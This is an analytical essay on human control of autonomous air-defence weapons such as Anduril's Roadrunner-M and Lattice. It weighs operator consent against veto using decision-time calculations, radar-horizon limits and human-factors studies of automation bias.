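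The Directive's definition of supervision requires that operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. That may be after the first shot is fired, so the definition does not guarantee a veto over every shot. This makes sense for a gun that fires long bursts at a rocket, but it is less reassuring if the first shot is a missile and the target turns out to be an airliner.

### Launch, attack and recall

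In the 2023 demonstration, a sentry tower spotted the target, a fixed-wing drone, and sent its speed and course to Lattice. TWZ, citing Bloomberg, reports that the test pilot looked at images of the drone, manually marked it as hostile and launched Roadrunner-M. The interceptor flew towards the drone and sent back its own images and sensor data. The pilot then ordered it to attack.

The pilot's order was consent, and he gave it with better information than he had at launch. The demonstration cannot show what the interceptor would have done without that order. Finding out would require a test in which the pilot withholds it.

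With a Stinger, launch and attack are a single decision. Roadrunner-M splits them, because an interceptor that can come back has not yet committed anyone to an attack. Recall adds a third decision, and each of the three can have a different relationship to the loop:

- **Launch.** In the demonstration, a person ordered it. An armed force could instead let software launch the interceptor at any suspicious track unless the operator objected. A needless launch wastes a sortie but does not destroy anything.
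- **Attack.** A person ordered this too. It is the decision that matters most for friendly fire and civilian deaths, and the one that people usually have in mind when they speak of the loop.
- **Recall.** Before the attack order, a recall only brings back an uncommitted aircraft. After the order it would be a veto, but Anduril has not disclosed how late a recall still works. At about 1,000 km/h, the interceptor covers its last kilometre in under four seconds.

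If software launched the interceptor and a person approved the attack, the crew would be on the loop for the launch and in the loop for the attack. Calling the whole weapon "on the loop" would be accurate only for the launch, and would probably alarm people by implying that it could attack without a person's approval.

Anduril's wording does not make clear which arrangement it means. In 2025 the company called Roadrunner an "operator-supervised Autonomous Air Vehicle" (SOFX, *Anduril Begins Mass Production of Roadrunner Interceptor Drone*, 2025). This is almost the Directive's phrase, but it has "air vehicle" in place of "weapon system", and an aircraft can fly itself under supervision while a person still decides on every attack. Parsch describes the interceptor as circling in a designated area and then acting on the operator's command, which fits an arrangement where the operator must consent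 to each attack.

Anduril's clearest public statement on human control comes from Brose, who told Wired for Will Knight's *Anduril's New Drone Killer Is Locked on to AI-Powered Warfare* (2023) that there had to be "human agency" in identifying and classifying a threat, and "human accountability" for any action against it. AVweb's *Drone Hunting Jet Drone Unveiled* repeats the remark and concludes that a person will pull the trigger.

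Brose's statement rules out software that classifies threats unaided, but it leaves room for an interceptor that attacks unless somebody stops it. A crew could meet both of his conditions by classifying a track as hostile before letting the interceptor proceed, because a person would have identified the threat and a commander could still answer for the result. The statement also expresses a belief he held in 2023, not a technical limit on the product. According to Defense Daily, Brose described Roadrunner's autonomy at the time as being at an early stage.

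### Permission as a setting

A demonstration in West Texas on 10 September 2024 suggests that software settings can determine whether a human gives consent or holds a veto. Anduril showed journalists a version of Lattice for air combat, with one technician controlling four small jets that stood in for larger combat drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes the test, for which Anduril paid the reporters' travel costs. The software requested authorisation to intercept a simulated aircraft and, when the aircraft entered a no-fly zone, to attack it. The technician approved both requests, and one of the jets then "fired" a simulated missile.

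Before the flight, mission planners can draw the patrol area, choose formations and require the jets "to ask for permission before engaging". Planners can presumably also leave out that requirement. The jets would then attack without asking, and the technician could veto an attack only while the radio link worked and there was time. Anduril demonstrated only the mode in which the jets ask for permission, and it did not fly a Roadrunner. It is still reasonable to infer that Roadrunner-M could switch modes in the same way, because it can run on Lattice.

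Such a setting makes it hard for outsiders to classify a weapon by inspecting it. Two identical interceptors could sit in neighbouring launch boxes, one set to wait for approval and the other not. The setting also introduces a new risk of error, because an operator who wrongly believes the system will wait may not hurry to stop it. Kevin Chlan, Anduril's director for air dominance, said in Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024) that he wanted drone wingmen to be "predictable". A crew can predict what a system will do only if it knows which mode is on. The Directive requires a clear indication of which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

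Anduril's Altius drones show the difference between what a weapon can do and how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, notes that Anduril has marketed Altius as having an "operator on the loop" and that the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would put the operator in the loop.

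The Directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and as semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. Altius might meet both definitions. For official review, the Directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, which is sensible if changing the mode takes only a new setting.

### Groups that grow or scatter

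If twelve Shaheds approach a base and the operator selects all of them with one command, the weapon is still semi-autonomous under the Directive, because "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" is a specific target group. "All Shaheds" would not qualify, since the 2023 text excludes general classes and types of target. Human Rights Watch had read the 2012 version more loosely, as covering "types of targets" that an operator had selected. The loop definitions do not specify how many attacks a single command may cover.

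Which attacks the operator has approved depends on how the software stores the command. If it stores a list of twelve tracks, a thirteenth object needs a new decision. If it stores a description, such as anything flying low and slowly in a certain area, the software checks whether the thirteenth object fits, and that object could be a light aircraft. The operator would have consented to only twelve attacks and would have, at best, a veto over the thirteenth.

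A group of targets can also break up after a human has approved an attack on it. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. Doing so, according to the article, would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original approval. The article calls for the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a group has to be.

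In air defence the answer should depend on tracking. If the radar has followed each drone without a break, the objects are the ones the operator selected, however far apart they have flown. If the software lost the tracks and is now searching for anything similar, it is selecting new targets. The Directive is consistent with this, since it requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended to end the engagement or obtain further input. But software that wrongly joins an old track to a new object would also transfer the operator's approval to that object, and neither the operator nor the software would detect the error.

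### Weapons that nobody can call back

If an operator approves an attack on one drone and jamming then cuts the data link, the operator can no longer call off the attack, but the interceptor can still hit the target that a person chose, much as a Stinger would. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, according to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the radio signal. If the link fails before approval, an interceptor that waits or flies home keeps the person in the loop, while one that picks a target itself is out of the loop. Anduril has not said publicly what Roadrunner-M does if it loses the link before approval.

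Russia's Yolka, a 1.3 kg interceptor drone that a soldier launches by hand to ram another drone, is harder to classify. Russian media describe it as fire-and-forget. It reportedly flies at up to 230 km/h over a range of 3 km, so a full-range flight at that speed lasts about 47 seconds. The soldier in effect selects the target if only one drone is in view, but if Yolka's camera picks up two, the software may choose between them, and one may be friendly.

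The Directive counts a homing weapon that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only what the operator selected. The same weapon could therefore fit the definition less clearly in a crowded sky than in an empty one. Roadrunner-M has a similar problem once its own seeker takes over. The images it sends back should help, as long as the operator looks at them before ordering the attack.

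With Israel's Harpy, people don't make even that initial choice of a particular target. They choose where to send it and what type of target it hunts, but it picks out the individual radar itself. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars, including the kind that air-defence crews depend on. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and in loop terms nobody consents to the particular attack. Harpy also shows that a weapon can be autonomous without being very sophisticated, since a radar's own transmissions reveal where it is.

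Battlefield evidence rarely shows who selected the target. A 2021 United Nations report discussed the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya's civil war. According to Just Security, the drones found and attacked convoys and retreating troops without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. A missing connection would prove that nobody could veto the attack while it was happening, but someone could still have selected the target beforehand.

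Newer reports from Ukraine raise the same difficulty. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. But a Shahed flying a preset route to a target someone chose before take-off also needs no link to its operators. The chip and cameras make it more plausible that the drone selected its own target, though it could also have used them to navigate.

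The same article reports a stronger claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He says that ten drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to identify and attack Russian soldiers. If this is accurate, humans were out of the loop, because the drones selected their targets after losing the link. The claim has no independent confirmation.

### Objections to the loop

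Some lawyers would rather drop the loop metaphor. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued that regulators tend to use "human in the loop" for anyone involved in one decision alongside an algorithm. According to DiNapoli, they say this usage lumps together people in the loop and people on it, and obscures the role of everyone who shaped the system earlier. They also list nine roles for the human, from correcting the machine's errors to taking the blame or keeping a job. A rule that demands "a human in the loop" does not specify which of these roles the person should fill.

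DiNapoli adds that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same ambiguity affects weapons. James Baker, in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, holds that a human is always in the loop, since people write the code and choose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The operator of an air-defence battery in automatic mode could therefore be in the loop by Baker's definition and out of it by Rasmussen's.

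The terms also set no standard for what the person must understand or be able to change. Somebody who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, shows how little the label can mean. An Army publication says that an operator certifies the target, which sounds like consent. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, says that the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. Under either description, the operator has hardly any time to judge the target.

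The image also draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal safety investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system made their errors more likely. In air defence, software determines which tracks appear on the screen and which look most urgent, so it can influence a decision that formally belongs to the operator. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system.

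DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop terms and instead examine the whole system of people and machines, with "meaningful human control" as the standard. He argues convincingly that having a human in the loop does not guarantee safety, but his case is weaker against using the terms to describe who has to act for a shot to occur. He accepts that they may be useful for isolated, well-defined decisions, and the decision to attack a single radar track is close to that. Writers can remove much of the ambiguity by specifying whether they mean the decision to launch, attack or recall.

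A tester can check which term applies by presenting the system with a hostile track, leaving the controls alone and seeing whether it fires. The difference matters when the operator is distracted or communications are jammed. A system that needs consent will then hold fire, and a hostile drone may get through. A system that fires unless vetoed will attack the drone, but it will also attack an airliner that the software has labelled hostile. The difference shrinks as operators come to approve whatever the software proposes, because an operator who approves everything will shoot down the airliner in either mode.

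## The argument from speed, worked out in seconds

The usual case for replacing consent with a veto is that people are too slow to approve every shot. The argument runs like this:

1. Air attacks leave too little time for a person to judge each target.
2. Waiting for approval uses up that time, so some targets get through.
3. A person supervising the weapon can still stop bad shots.
4. A veto therefore protects more people than a rule of consent.

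Companies that sell the equipment argue the first two points most strongly. In an announcement of its Army fire-control work, reprinted in Joint Forces News as *Anduril Selected for US Army IBCS-M Programme* (2025), Anduril warns that drones can swarm by the hundreds and strike "before human decision loops close". *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects people to be in the loop at first and outside it later.

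*Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* (Casey, 2025), a US Army major's proposal, supports this argument and calls for machine guns that find and shoot drones by themselves while soldiers supervise. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief essay on Ukraine's drone war, states the conclusion most directly. It holds that approving every interception during a saturation attack can lead to more military and civilian deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that doesn't need approval for each interception, but the essay gives no casualty figures for either approach.

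### How many seconds are left

A crew has to stop a target before it gets too close, because debris or a damaged drone can still reach the base. The time available for a decision is what remains after the other steps:

Time to decide = (detection distance − last safe intercept distance) / target speed − interceptor flight time − time to track and identify

The calculation starts with the time the target takes to fly from where the radar detects it to the last point where it is safe to hit it. The interceptor has to reach that point by then, so its flight time is subtracted from the total, along with the time spent on tracking and identification.

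The table shows the calculation for two targets that a radar first detects 15 km away. It assumes a last safe distance of 3 km and an interceptor that flies at 250 m/s. All values are illustrative.

| | Propeller drone | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Flight from 15 km to 3 km | 240 s | 48 s |
| Interceptor flight | 12 s | 12 s |
| Tracking and identification | 30 s | 30 s |
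| **Left to decide** | **198 s** | **6 s** |

With about 200 seconds, an operator can study a picture of the drone and call a neighbouring unit. Fifteen kilometres is generous for a drone, but even at the Congressional Budget Office's figure of about 6 miles, the operator would have around 90 seconds. Against the cruise missile, the operator has 6 seconds, which is enough time to press a button but not to check much first.

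Even so, the case for the veto is weaker than it seems when only one missile is attacking. Suppose a proper check takes 15 seconds. If the missile appears more than about 17 km away, the operator can finish the check and approve the shot in time. If it appears less than 13.5 km away, even an automatic launch will be too late. Waiting for consent therefore prevents an interception only when the missile appears between those distances.

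The same limit applies to drones launched close by. From 5 km away, the drone in the table reaches the 3 km line in 40 seconds, while tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight take 42 seconds. Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, deputy commander of US Northern Command, answered "No" in August when asked whether he could defend the country against a swarm launched inside its borders (DroneXL, 2026). He said he lacked the sensors to see a swarm forming and, in some places, might have nothing to shoot it with. Removing the operator's approval would not supply the missing sensors or weapons.

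### Why low flyers appear late

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects until they are close. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from a radar handbook, gives a rule of thumb for the greatest distance at which a radar can see a target:

Range = 1.23 × (√radar height + √target height)

The heights are in feet and the range is in nautical miles (1.852 km each). The factor of 1.23 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly and lets them reach a little past the visible horizon.

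Raising the sensor greatly extends its range. For a target at 300 feet, CSIS's *Extending the Horizon* gives a range of about 25 nautical miles for a sensor 10 feet off the ground, and 144 for one on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet. The next table applies the rule to the cruise missile above, keeping the other assumptions the same.

| What limits detection | Distance | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
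| A ridge hides the missile until it is 15 km away | 15 km | 6 s |
| Missile at 100 ft, radar at 10 ft, flat ground | 30 km | 66 s |
| Missile at 300 ft, radar at 10 ft, flat ground | 47 km | about 130 s |
| Missile at 300 ft, radar at 10,000 ft | 267 km | about 17 min |

These distances are upper limits, because a radar may not be powerful enough to pick out a small missile at 267 km. Radar balloons can also break loose, as a US prototype did in bad weather in 2015, drifting for hundreds of miles before crashing in Pennsylvania.

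Much of the shortage of time therefore comes from a lack of sensors. Tom Karako of CSIS, interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *On the Radar*, said that the Earth's curvature limits "the time to decide" and recommended over-the-horizon radars and sensors on towers and balloons. He considered it even harder to verify that an unidentified object is a threat and not a friendly aircraft, and firing sooner does not make that easier.

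Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, also thought that having more sensors, intelligence and people was more important than autonomy. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) quotes him as wanting a system that identifies a threat and selects the right interceptor automatically, but none of his quoted remarks is as bold as the headline.

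More sensors do not always let defenders detect drones much farther away. Kharkiv is close to the Russian border, so its defenders have very little time between detecting a drone and having to destroy it. Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, used the city as his example at a 2026 conference reported by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. He said that one radar could not detect every drone and that people struggled to process the data from a mass raid quickly enough.

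### Twenty targets, one operator

Lebedenko's second point is the better argument for automation. Suppose 20 of the slow drones appear together at 15 km. The operator has about 200 seconds and each check takes 15, so one person can check 13 of the 20 tracks before time runs out.

The operator checks 13 tracks under either consent or veto. The weapon does not fire at the other seven under consent, but fires at all of them unchecked under veto. If six of the seven are hostile drones and one is a friendly aircraft, consent lets the six drones through, while veto may stop them but may also shoot down the friendly aircraft.

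The order in which the operator checks tracks should also depend on the mode. When the system needs consent to fire, the operator should start with the tracks most likely to be hostile, because any drone left unchecked gets through. Under a veto, the operator should check the doubtful tracks first, since the system will shoot any friendly aircraft the operator doesn't get to. Good sorting reduces the difference between the two modes because the operator spends less time on checks that would not change the outcome.

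There are several ways to check all 20 tracks without giving up consent. A second operator would be enough, if the two divided the tracks properly. So would detecting the drones at about 20 km instead of 15, which would give one operator 300 seconds. Filters can also help. Lebedenko said systems already in use remove up to half of the false targets. If 14 of the 20 tracks were birds or decoys, removing seven would leave 13, the number one operator can check.

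Software can also save time on the tasks surrounding the decision to fire. Casey complains that soldiers need minutes to send one target report on the Army's current battlefield computers because they have to click on and type into each field. Automating the report would free a soldier's attention while leaving the decision to fire with the soldier. Anduril says its software for the Army reduces the operator's workload and shortens the time from detection to defeat, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025). If such software cut tracking and identification from 30 seconds to 10, the operator facing the cruise missile would have 26 seconds to decide instead of 6. Faster software therefore makes it easier to keep requiring the operator's consent, although its makers usually present speed as a reason to reduce that requirement.

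These remedies stop being enough as raids grow. Checking 200 drones in 200 seconds would take 16 people working in parallel. Defenders who expect raids of that size must fire at some targets unchecked, let some drones through, or approve targets in groups.

### The supervisor has the same seconds

An operator who doesn't have time to approve a good shot usually won't have time to veto a bad one either, because the check takes 15 seconds in both cases. In the 6-second case, a weapon that fires unless stopped will launch before the check is finished, even if the operator is perfectly alert and makes no mistakes.

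Casey opens his article with an imagined battle that shows the difficulty. A sergeant's gun sounds a warning tone and turns towards a group of drones. He can press an override button, but "he wasn't sure what to do yet". On a map display, the drones appear to be in the wrong place to be friendly. The software classifies them as a threat, and the gun opens fire almost immediately. The drones turn out to be hostile, but if they had been friendly, the sergeant's override would have come too late to save them.

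Operators have even less time per target when a system engages many drones at once. In October 2026 the Israeli-American company Skapion presented an air defence that it says can attack more than 100 drones at once, either autonomously or under one operator. Chip.pl's *100 dronów kontra jeden operator. Twórca Żelaznej Kopuły chce zmienić zasady wojny* (2026) points out that nobody has publicly confirmed these abilities, and that sensors could mistake birds or civilian drones for targets. With 200 seconds for 100 targets, the operator would have two seconds for each.

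Time pressure also makes human approval less meaningful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, imagines a naval officer who sees a target with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She authorises the strike because she has no time to ask about the remaining 6 per cent, so the group calls her a human in the loop "in name only". *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, an opinion piece in the Columbus Free Press, similarly warns that approval could become a "procedural checkbox". It also says that Anduril presents Lattice as faster than human decision loops, but the company's announcement uses that phrase to describe the attacking drones. Anduril does say that older command software is too slow to stop them.

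A veto is more useful when the supervisor can act early and on many targets at once. If air traffic control warns that a medical helicopter is about to cross the area, the supervisor can suspend firing in that sector before any track turns red. That order can prevent a wrongful shot without a 15-second check of every object.

### When firing unchecked is better

Whether veto protects more people depends on the targets that nobody has time to check. Let p be the chance that such a target is hostile, L the average harm done by a leaker and W the average harm of a wrongful shot. Holding fire then costs p × L on average, and firing costs (1 − p) × W. Firing does less harm when:

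p / (1 − p) > W / L

The left side is the odds that the target is hostile, which must exceed the harm of a wrongful shot divided by the harm of letting a hostile drone through. The interceptor's chance of missing drops out because a miss leaves the target unharmed, whether it is a drone or an airliner. The inequality also omits the interceptor's price.

Suppose software labels 99 per cent of hostile tracks correctly and wrongly labels 1 per cent of innocent ones as hostile. Each attacker that gets through kills one person on average. In the first case below, the airspace is closed and the only innocent aircraft is a friendly jet with a crew of two. In the second, two attack drones fly among 40 airliners, each carrying 150 people.

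| | Nearly empty sky | Sky with airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 20 | 2 |
| Innocent tracks | 1 | 40 |
| Odds that a "hostile" label is right | 1,980 to 1 | about 5 to 1 |
| Odds needed to fire unchecked | 2 to 1 | 150 to 1 |
| Which does less harm? | Firing | Holding fire |

The software is equally accurate in both cases. In the second, most aircraft are harmless, so even a low error rate makes a large share of the alarms false, and each mistake could kill far more people. A raid of 20 drones among the same airliners would raise the odds that an alarm is correct to about 50 to 1, which is still too low.

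The Navy's Phalanx gun fits the first case fairly well. According to Defense One, it has long fired at fast-approaching objects without human permission, and a mistake on open water is unlikely to be catastrophic. A battery beside an international airport is close to the second case unless controllers have cleared the airspace.

The rule depends heavily on what a leaker would do. If the hostile object were a cruise missile that would kill 50 people in a barracks, the odds needed would fall from 150 to 1 to 3 to 1. The rule would then favour firing at odds of 5 to 1, which means a one-in-six risk of destroying an airliner. A commander could reasonably refuse. Many people think it is worse to kill passengers than to fail to stop an enemy from killing soldiers, and anyone who holds that view should give W a higher value than a count of deaths would.

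The odds are also hard to know. Errors come in clusters, because an outdated flight plan or the wrong cryptographic key can make many friendly aircraft look hostile at once. An average error rate of 1 per cent doesn't predict how many errors will occur on such a day. Lattice's perfect result at Yuma covered only four targets, by Anduril's count, and is almost no evidence of how often the software mislabels an airliner. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its odds are at least 150 to 1, a tester would need about 450 "hostile" labels in realistic traffic, all of them correct.

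### What Roadrunner-M changes

Both sides of the argument can cite Roadrunner-M. The formula supports the claim in Anduril's launch text, carried by Manufacturing Business Technology's *Anduril Debuts Twin-Jet Autonomous Aircraft for Combatting Aerial Threats*, that early launch gives operators more time. If the interceptor takes off at the first detection, it flies while the crew is still identifying the target. It can be close to the meeting point by the time the crew has to decide, so its 12 seconds of flight no longer reduce the time available.

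Against the cruise missile, this raises the time to decide from 6 seconds to as much as 18. That is enough for one 15-second check, so consent becomes possible. Crews can launch this early because they can recall the interceptor. TWZ adds that Roadrunners could patrol an area before any alarm, which might also lengthen the detection distance if their sensors are good enough.

The interceptor's camera helps the operator more with slow targets. A Roadrunner and a cruise missile flying towards each other close at roughly 500 metres per second. If the camera can make out the missile from 3 km away, the operator has about six seconds to look at it. After a missed pass, the interceptor would struggle to catch up. If the target is a propeller drone, the interceptor can turn round and look again.

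But Anduril also promotes "large-scale defensive launches" with one operator in charge of several squadrons, which uses up the time that early launch provides. Against the 20 drones, the extra 12 seconds let the operator check 14 tracks instead of 13. Only faster checks would make a real difference. If a close-up picture cut each check to 10 seconds, one person could check all 20, but would have to judge 20 video feeds in about three and a half minutes. A buyer who wants consent should therefore combine Roadrunner's early launch with more operators, since saving on operators will soon make the veto necessary.

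### Designs between consent and veto

Air forces can also choose different rules for different weapons. The US Air Force says of its new uncrewed combat jets, including Anduril's YFQ-44A, that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human", according to Defense Daily's *YFQ-44A Fired AMRAAM In Recent Test In Mojave Desert*. The defenders of a base have more reason to look for a compromise, because a base cannot move out of a missile's path, while a combat jet can sometimes turn away as its operator decides.

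If the 20 drones fly in four clear formations, an operator can approve attacks on them one formation at a time. At 30 seconds per formation, this takes two minutes. The operator's consent is still required, but the operator looks less closely at each drone and could miss a friendly one returning through the middle of a formation.

A commander can pre-approve automatic fire in a closed strip of airspace and require consent everywhere else. The commander then makes the difficult decision hours before the attack, with time to consult air traffic control. Software can also enforce no-fire limits. In Casey's imagined battle, one gun holds fire without anyone pressing a button because friendly troops are in front of it. The danger is that a civilian pilot strays into the zone or the map is out of date.

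With detection at 15 km and the other values above, a target flying faster than about 210 m/s leaves less than 15 seconds for a check. The software could fire at those targets unless the supervisor vetoes it, and wait for approval on slower ones. But friendly jets and airliners can also fly that fast, so the software would have to consider height and route too. The veto is also least useful against these fast targets, and with only 6 seconds to use it, the supervisor is close to being out of the loop.

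The Cipher Brief's essay on Ukraine would similarly leave frequent, urgent defensive shots to supervised software and slower, higher-stakes decisions to people. For human operators, it recommends limiting the number of priority alerts, merging duplicates and sorting the rest into tiers. It would treat an approval rate near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign, because the operator may have stopped judging the targets.

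A battery could combine these designs by requesting consent every time and following a preset default if no answer came before the last possible launch. The default could be to fire in closed airspace and to hold near an airport. Somebody would still have to change the setting when closed airspace reopened. If word of the reopening arrived late, the battery could fire at an airliner that its software had mislabelled and its operator had not yet reviewed.

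## Can a supervisor catch the machine's errors?

A veto prevents a wrong shot only if the operator notices the error, understands it and acts before the weapon fires. Even with enough time, the operator may be looking at the wrong thing. Much of the evidence comes from cockpits and from simulators in which one person supervises several uncrewed aircraft. Some of it is more than 20 years old, but it is still relevant because operators have changed much less than the software.

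### Four obstacles

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the software might label an aircraft hostile even though it is flying in a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. A biased operator accepts the label without checking the route, or checks the route but assumes the software has already accounted for it.

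Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, tends to fall the longer a watch lasts. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written at the US Air Force's staff college, Olson (2001) reports that people are poor monitors and often miss critical events. Boredom and overload both make them worse at monitoring, and overload does so by leading them to fix on a few striking cues and ignore the rest. An air-defence crew can go from boredom to overload within a minute when a raid fills a screen that has been empty all night.

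Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Even a diligent operator can lose it. If the software has been sorting the tracks, the operator may have seen every symbol and still not know why one turned red.

Loss of skill develops more slowly than the other three obstacles. Someone who has not identified an aircraft unaided for a year may be slow or wrong when the software fails. Olson describes a related problem, "inert knowledge", in which people have learned a procedure but cannot recall it when they need it, especially if they seldom use it. An afternoon-long experiment cannot measure how skills fade over months, so laboratory studies provide less evidence about this obstacle than about the others.

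### Approval against veto

Engineers call the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control by having people supervise up to four simulated aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, but that a follow-up study found no difference. They add that both studies applied one level of automation to everything, from steering the aircraft to running the mission. A benefit from approving route changes may not carry over to approving attacks.

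Cummings and Mitchell therefore automated the steering for everyone, kept the navigation aids the same and varied only the help with the mission. Their 12 participants included students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking enemy air defences. There were three people in each group:

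| Group | What the software did | Who fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | listed the schedule as text | the operator |
| Timeline | showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | the operator |
| Recommendation | also predicted busy periods and suggested changes | the operator |
| Veto | showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons | the software, unless the operator objected |

The veto group had up to 30 seconds to stop each shot. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, a quiet one with seven unexpected events and a busy one with thirteen. Sometimes a message cancelled a target, and attacking it afterwards counted as an error. The message appeared in red and came with a sound, according to the full account of the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005).

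Participants still destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, which means chance alone would rarely produce it.

The results are not good evidence of a difference between veto and manual firing. Both groups made more of these errors than the other two, but if the level of automation had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 88 per cent of the time. With only three people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The summary of the full account nevertheless states that veto led to more "catastrophic events" in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target, although the results section counts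 cancelled targets.

Cummings and Mitchell write only that the veto group's errors "may be a case of automation bias". Overload explains them at least as well. The manual group had no software that could fire for it, so its members cannot have erred by leaving the firing to a computer.

In other respects the veto group did well. Its aircraft spent less time waiting for instructions than any other group's, and its members had the best grasp of what was happening, probably because they had less to do. They were no better at predicting what would happen next. These awareness scores are questionable, though. Mitchell and colleagues found that participants' answers to questions during the test did not match an observer's ratings, so they dropped the answers and kept the ratings. The later article by Cummings and Mitchell reports what appear to be the same results, but says they came from the answers.

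In the busy session, 72 per cent of the time that aircraft spent waiting for a human arose because the operator had not realised that an aircraft needed attention. Only 11 per cent arose because the operator was dealing with another aircraft first. A quicker button would not help an operator who does not know that a track needs a second look.

### When approval breaks down

Requiring an operator's consent can also fail to catch errors. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents each. Air traffic control sent instructions, the automated flight deck proposed how to carry them out, and the pilots could accept or refuse. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a sound instruction in the wrong way.

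The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at noticing faulty execution, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson's review describes how some real flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach when a pilot enters a new runway. Pilots who don't expect this often miss it because they check only whether the change they asked for has happened.

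The same thing could happen in a battery. An operator approves an attack on one drone, but the software also sends an interceptor after a neighbouring track that it has wrongly grouped with that drone. The operator confirms that the first interceptor is on its way.

Too much trust in the machine does not fully explain why supervisors miss its errors. In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that low trust in the automation went with poorer detection, as did high trust in air traffic control. Teaching operators to be suspicious of their software may therefore not be enough. The air traffic control finding is a concern for networked air defence, where a "hostile" label may come from a higher headquarters and carry its authority.

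Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost touch with what the automation is doing. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) classifies accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop work, along with watching for a critical event. By this classification, an operator whose only job is to press "approve" is out of the loop, even though soldiers would describe that operator as in the loop.

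### Taking over late

An operator needs time to switch from following a machine to deciding whether to stop it. In Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), people used an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, for a navigation task, and the system then failed. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working the problem out to watching a computer do it. How much control they kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

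The experiment used a navigation task in which the penalty was delay, so it does not show that supervisors shoot down more friendly aircraft. But a delay of a few seconds is enough to make a veto useless against a fast target.

People who have lost awareness may also try to fix the wrong thing. Olson describes a simulator study in which software loaded instructions from air traffic control straight into the aircraft's computers. One instruction was to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. Pilots with the automatic loading were less likely to spot the mistake beforehand. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was following the instruction. An air-defence operator who sees an interceptor turn towards an unexpected track could similarly spend the last seconds looking for a fault in the interceptor when the error is in the track's label.

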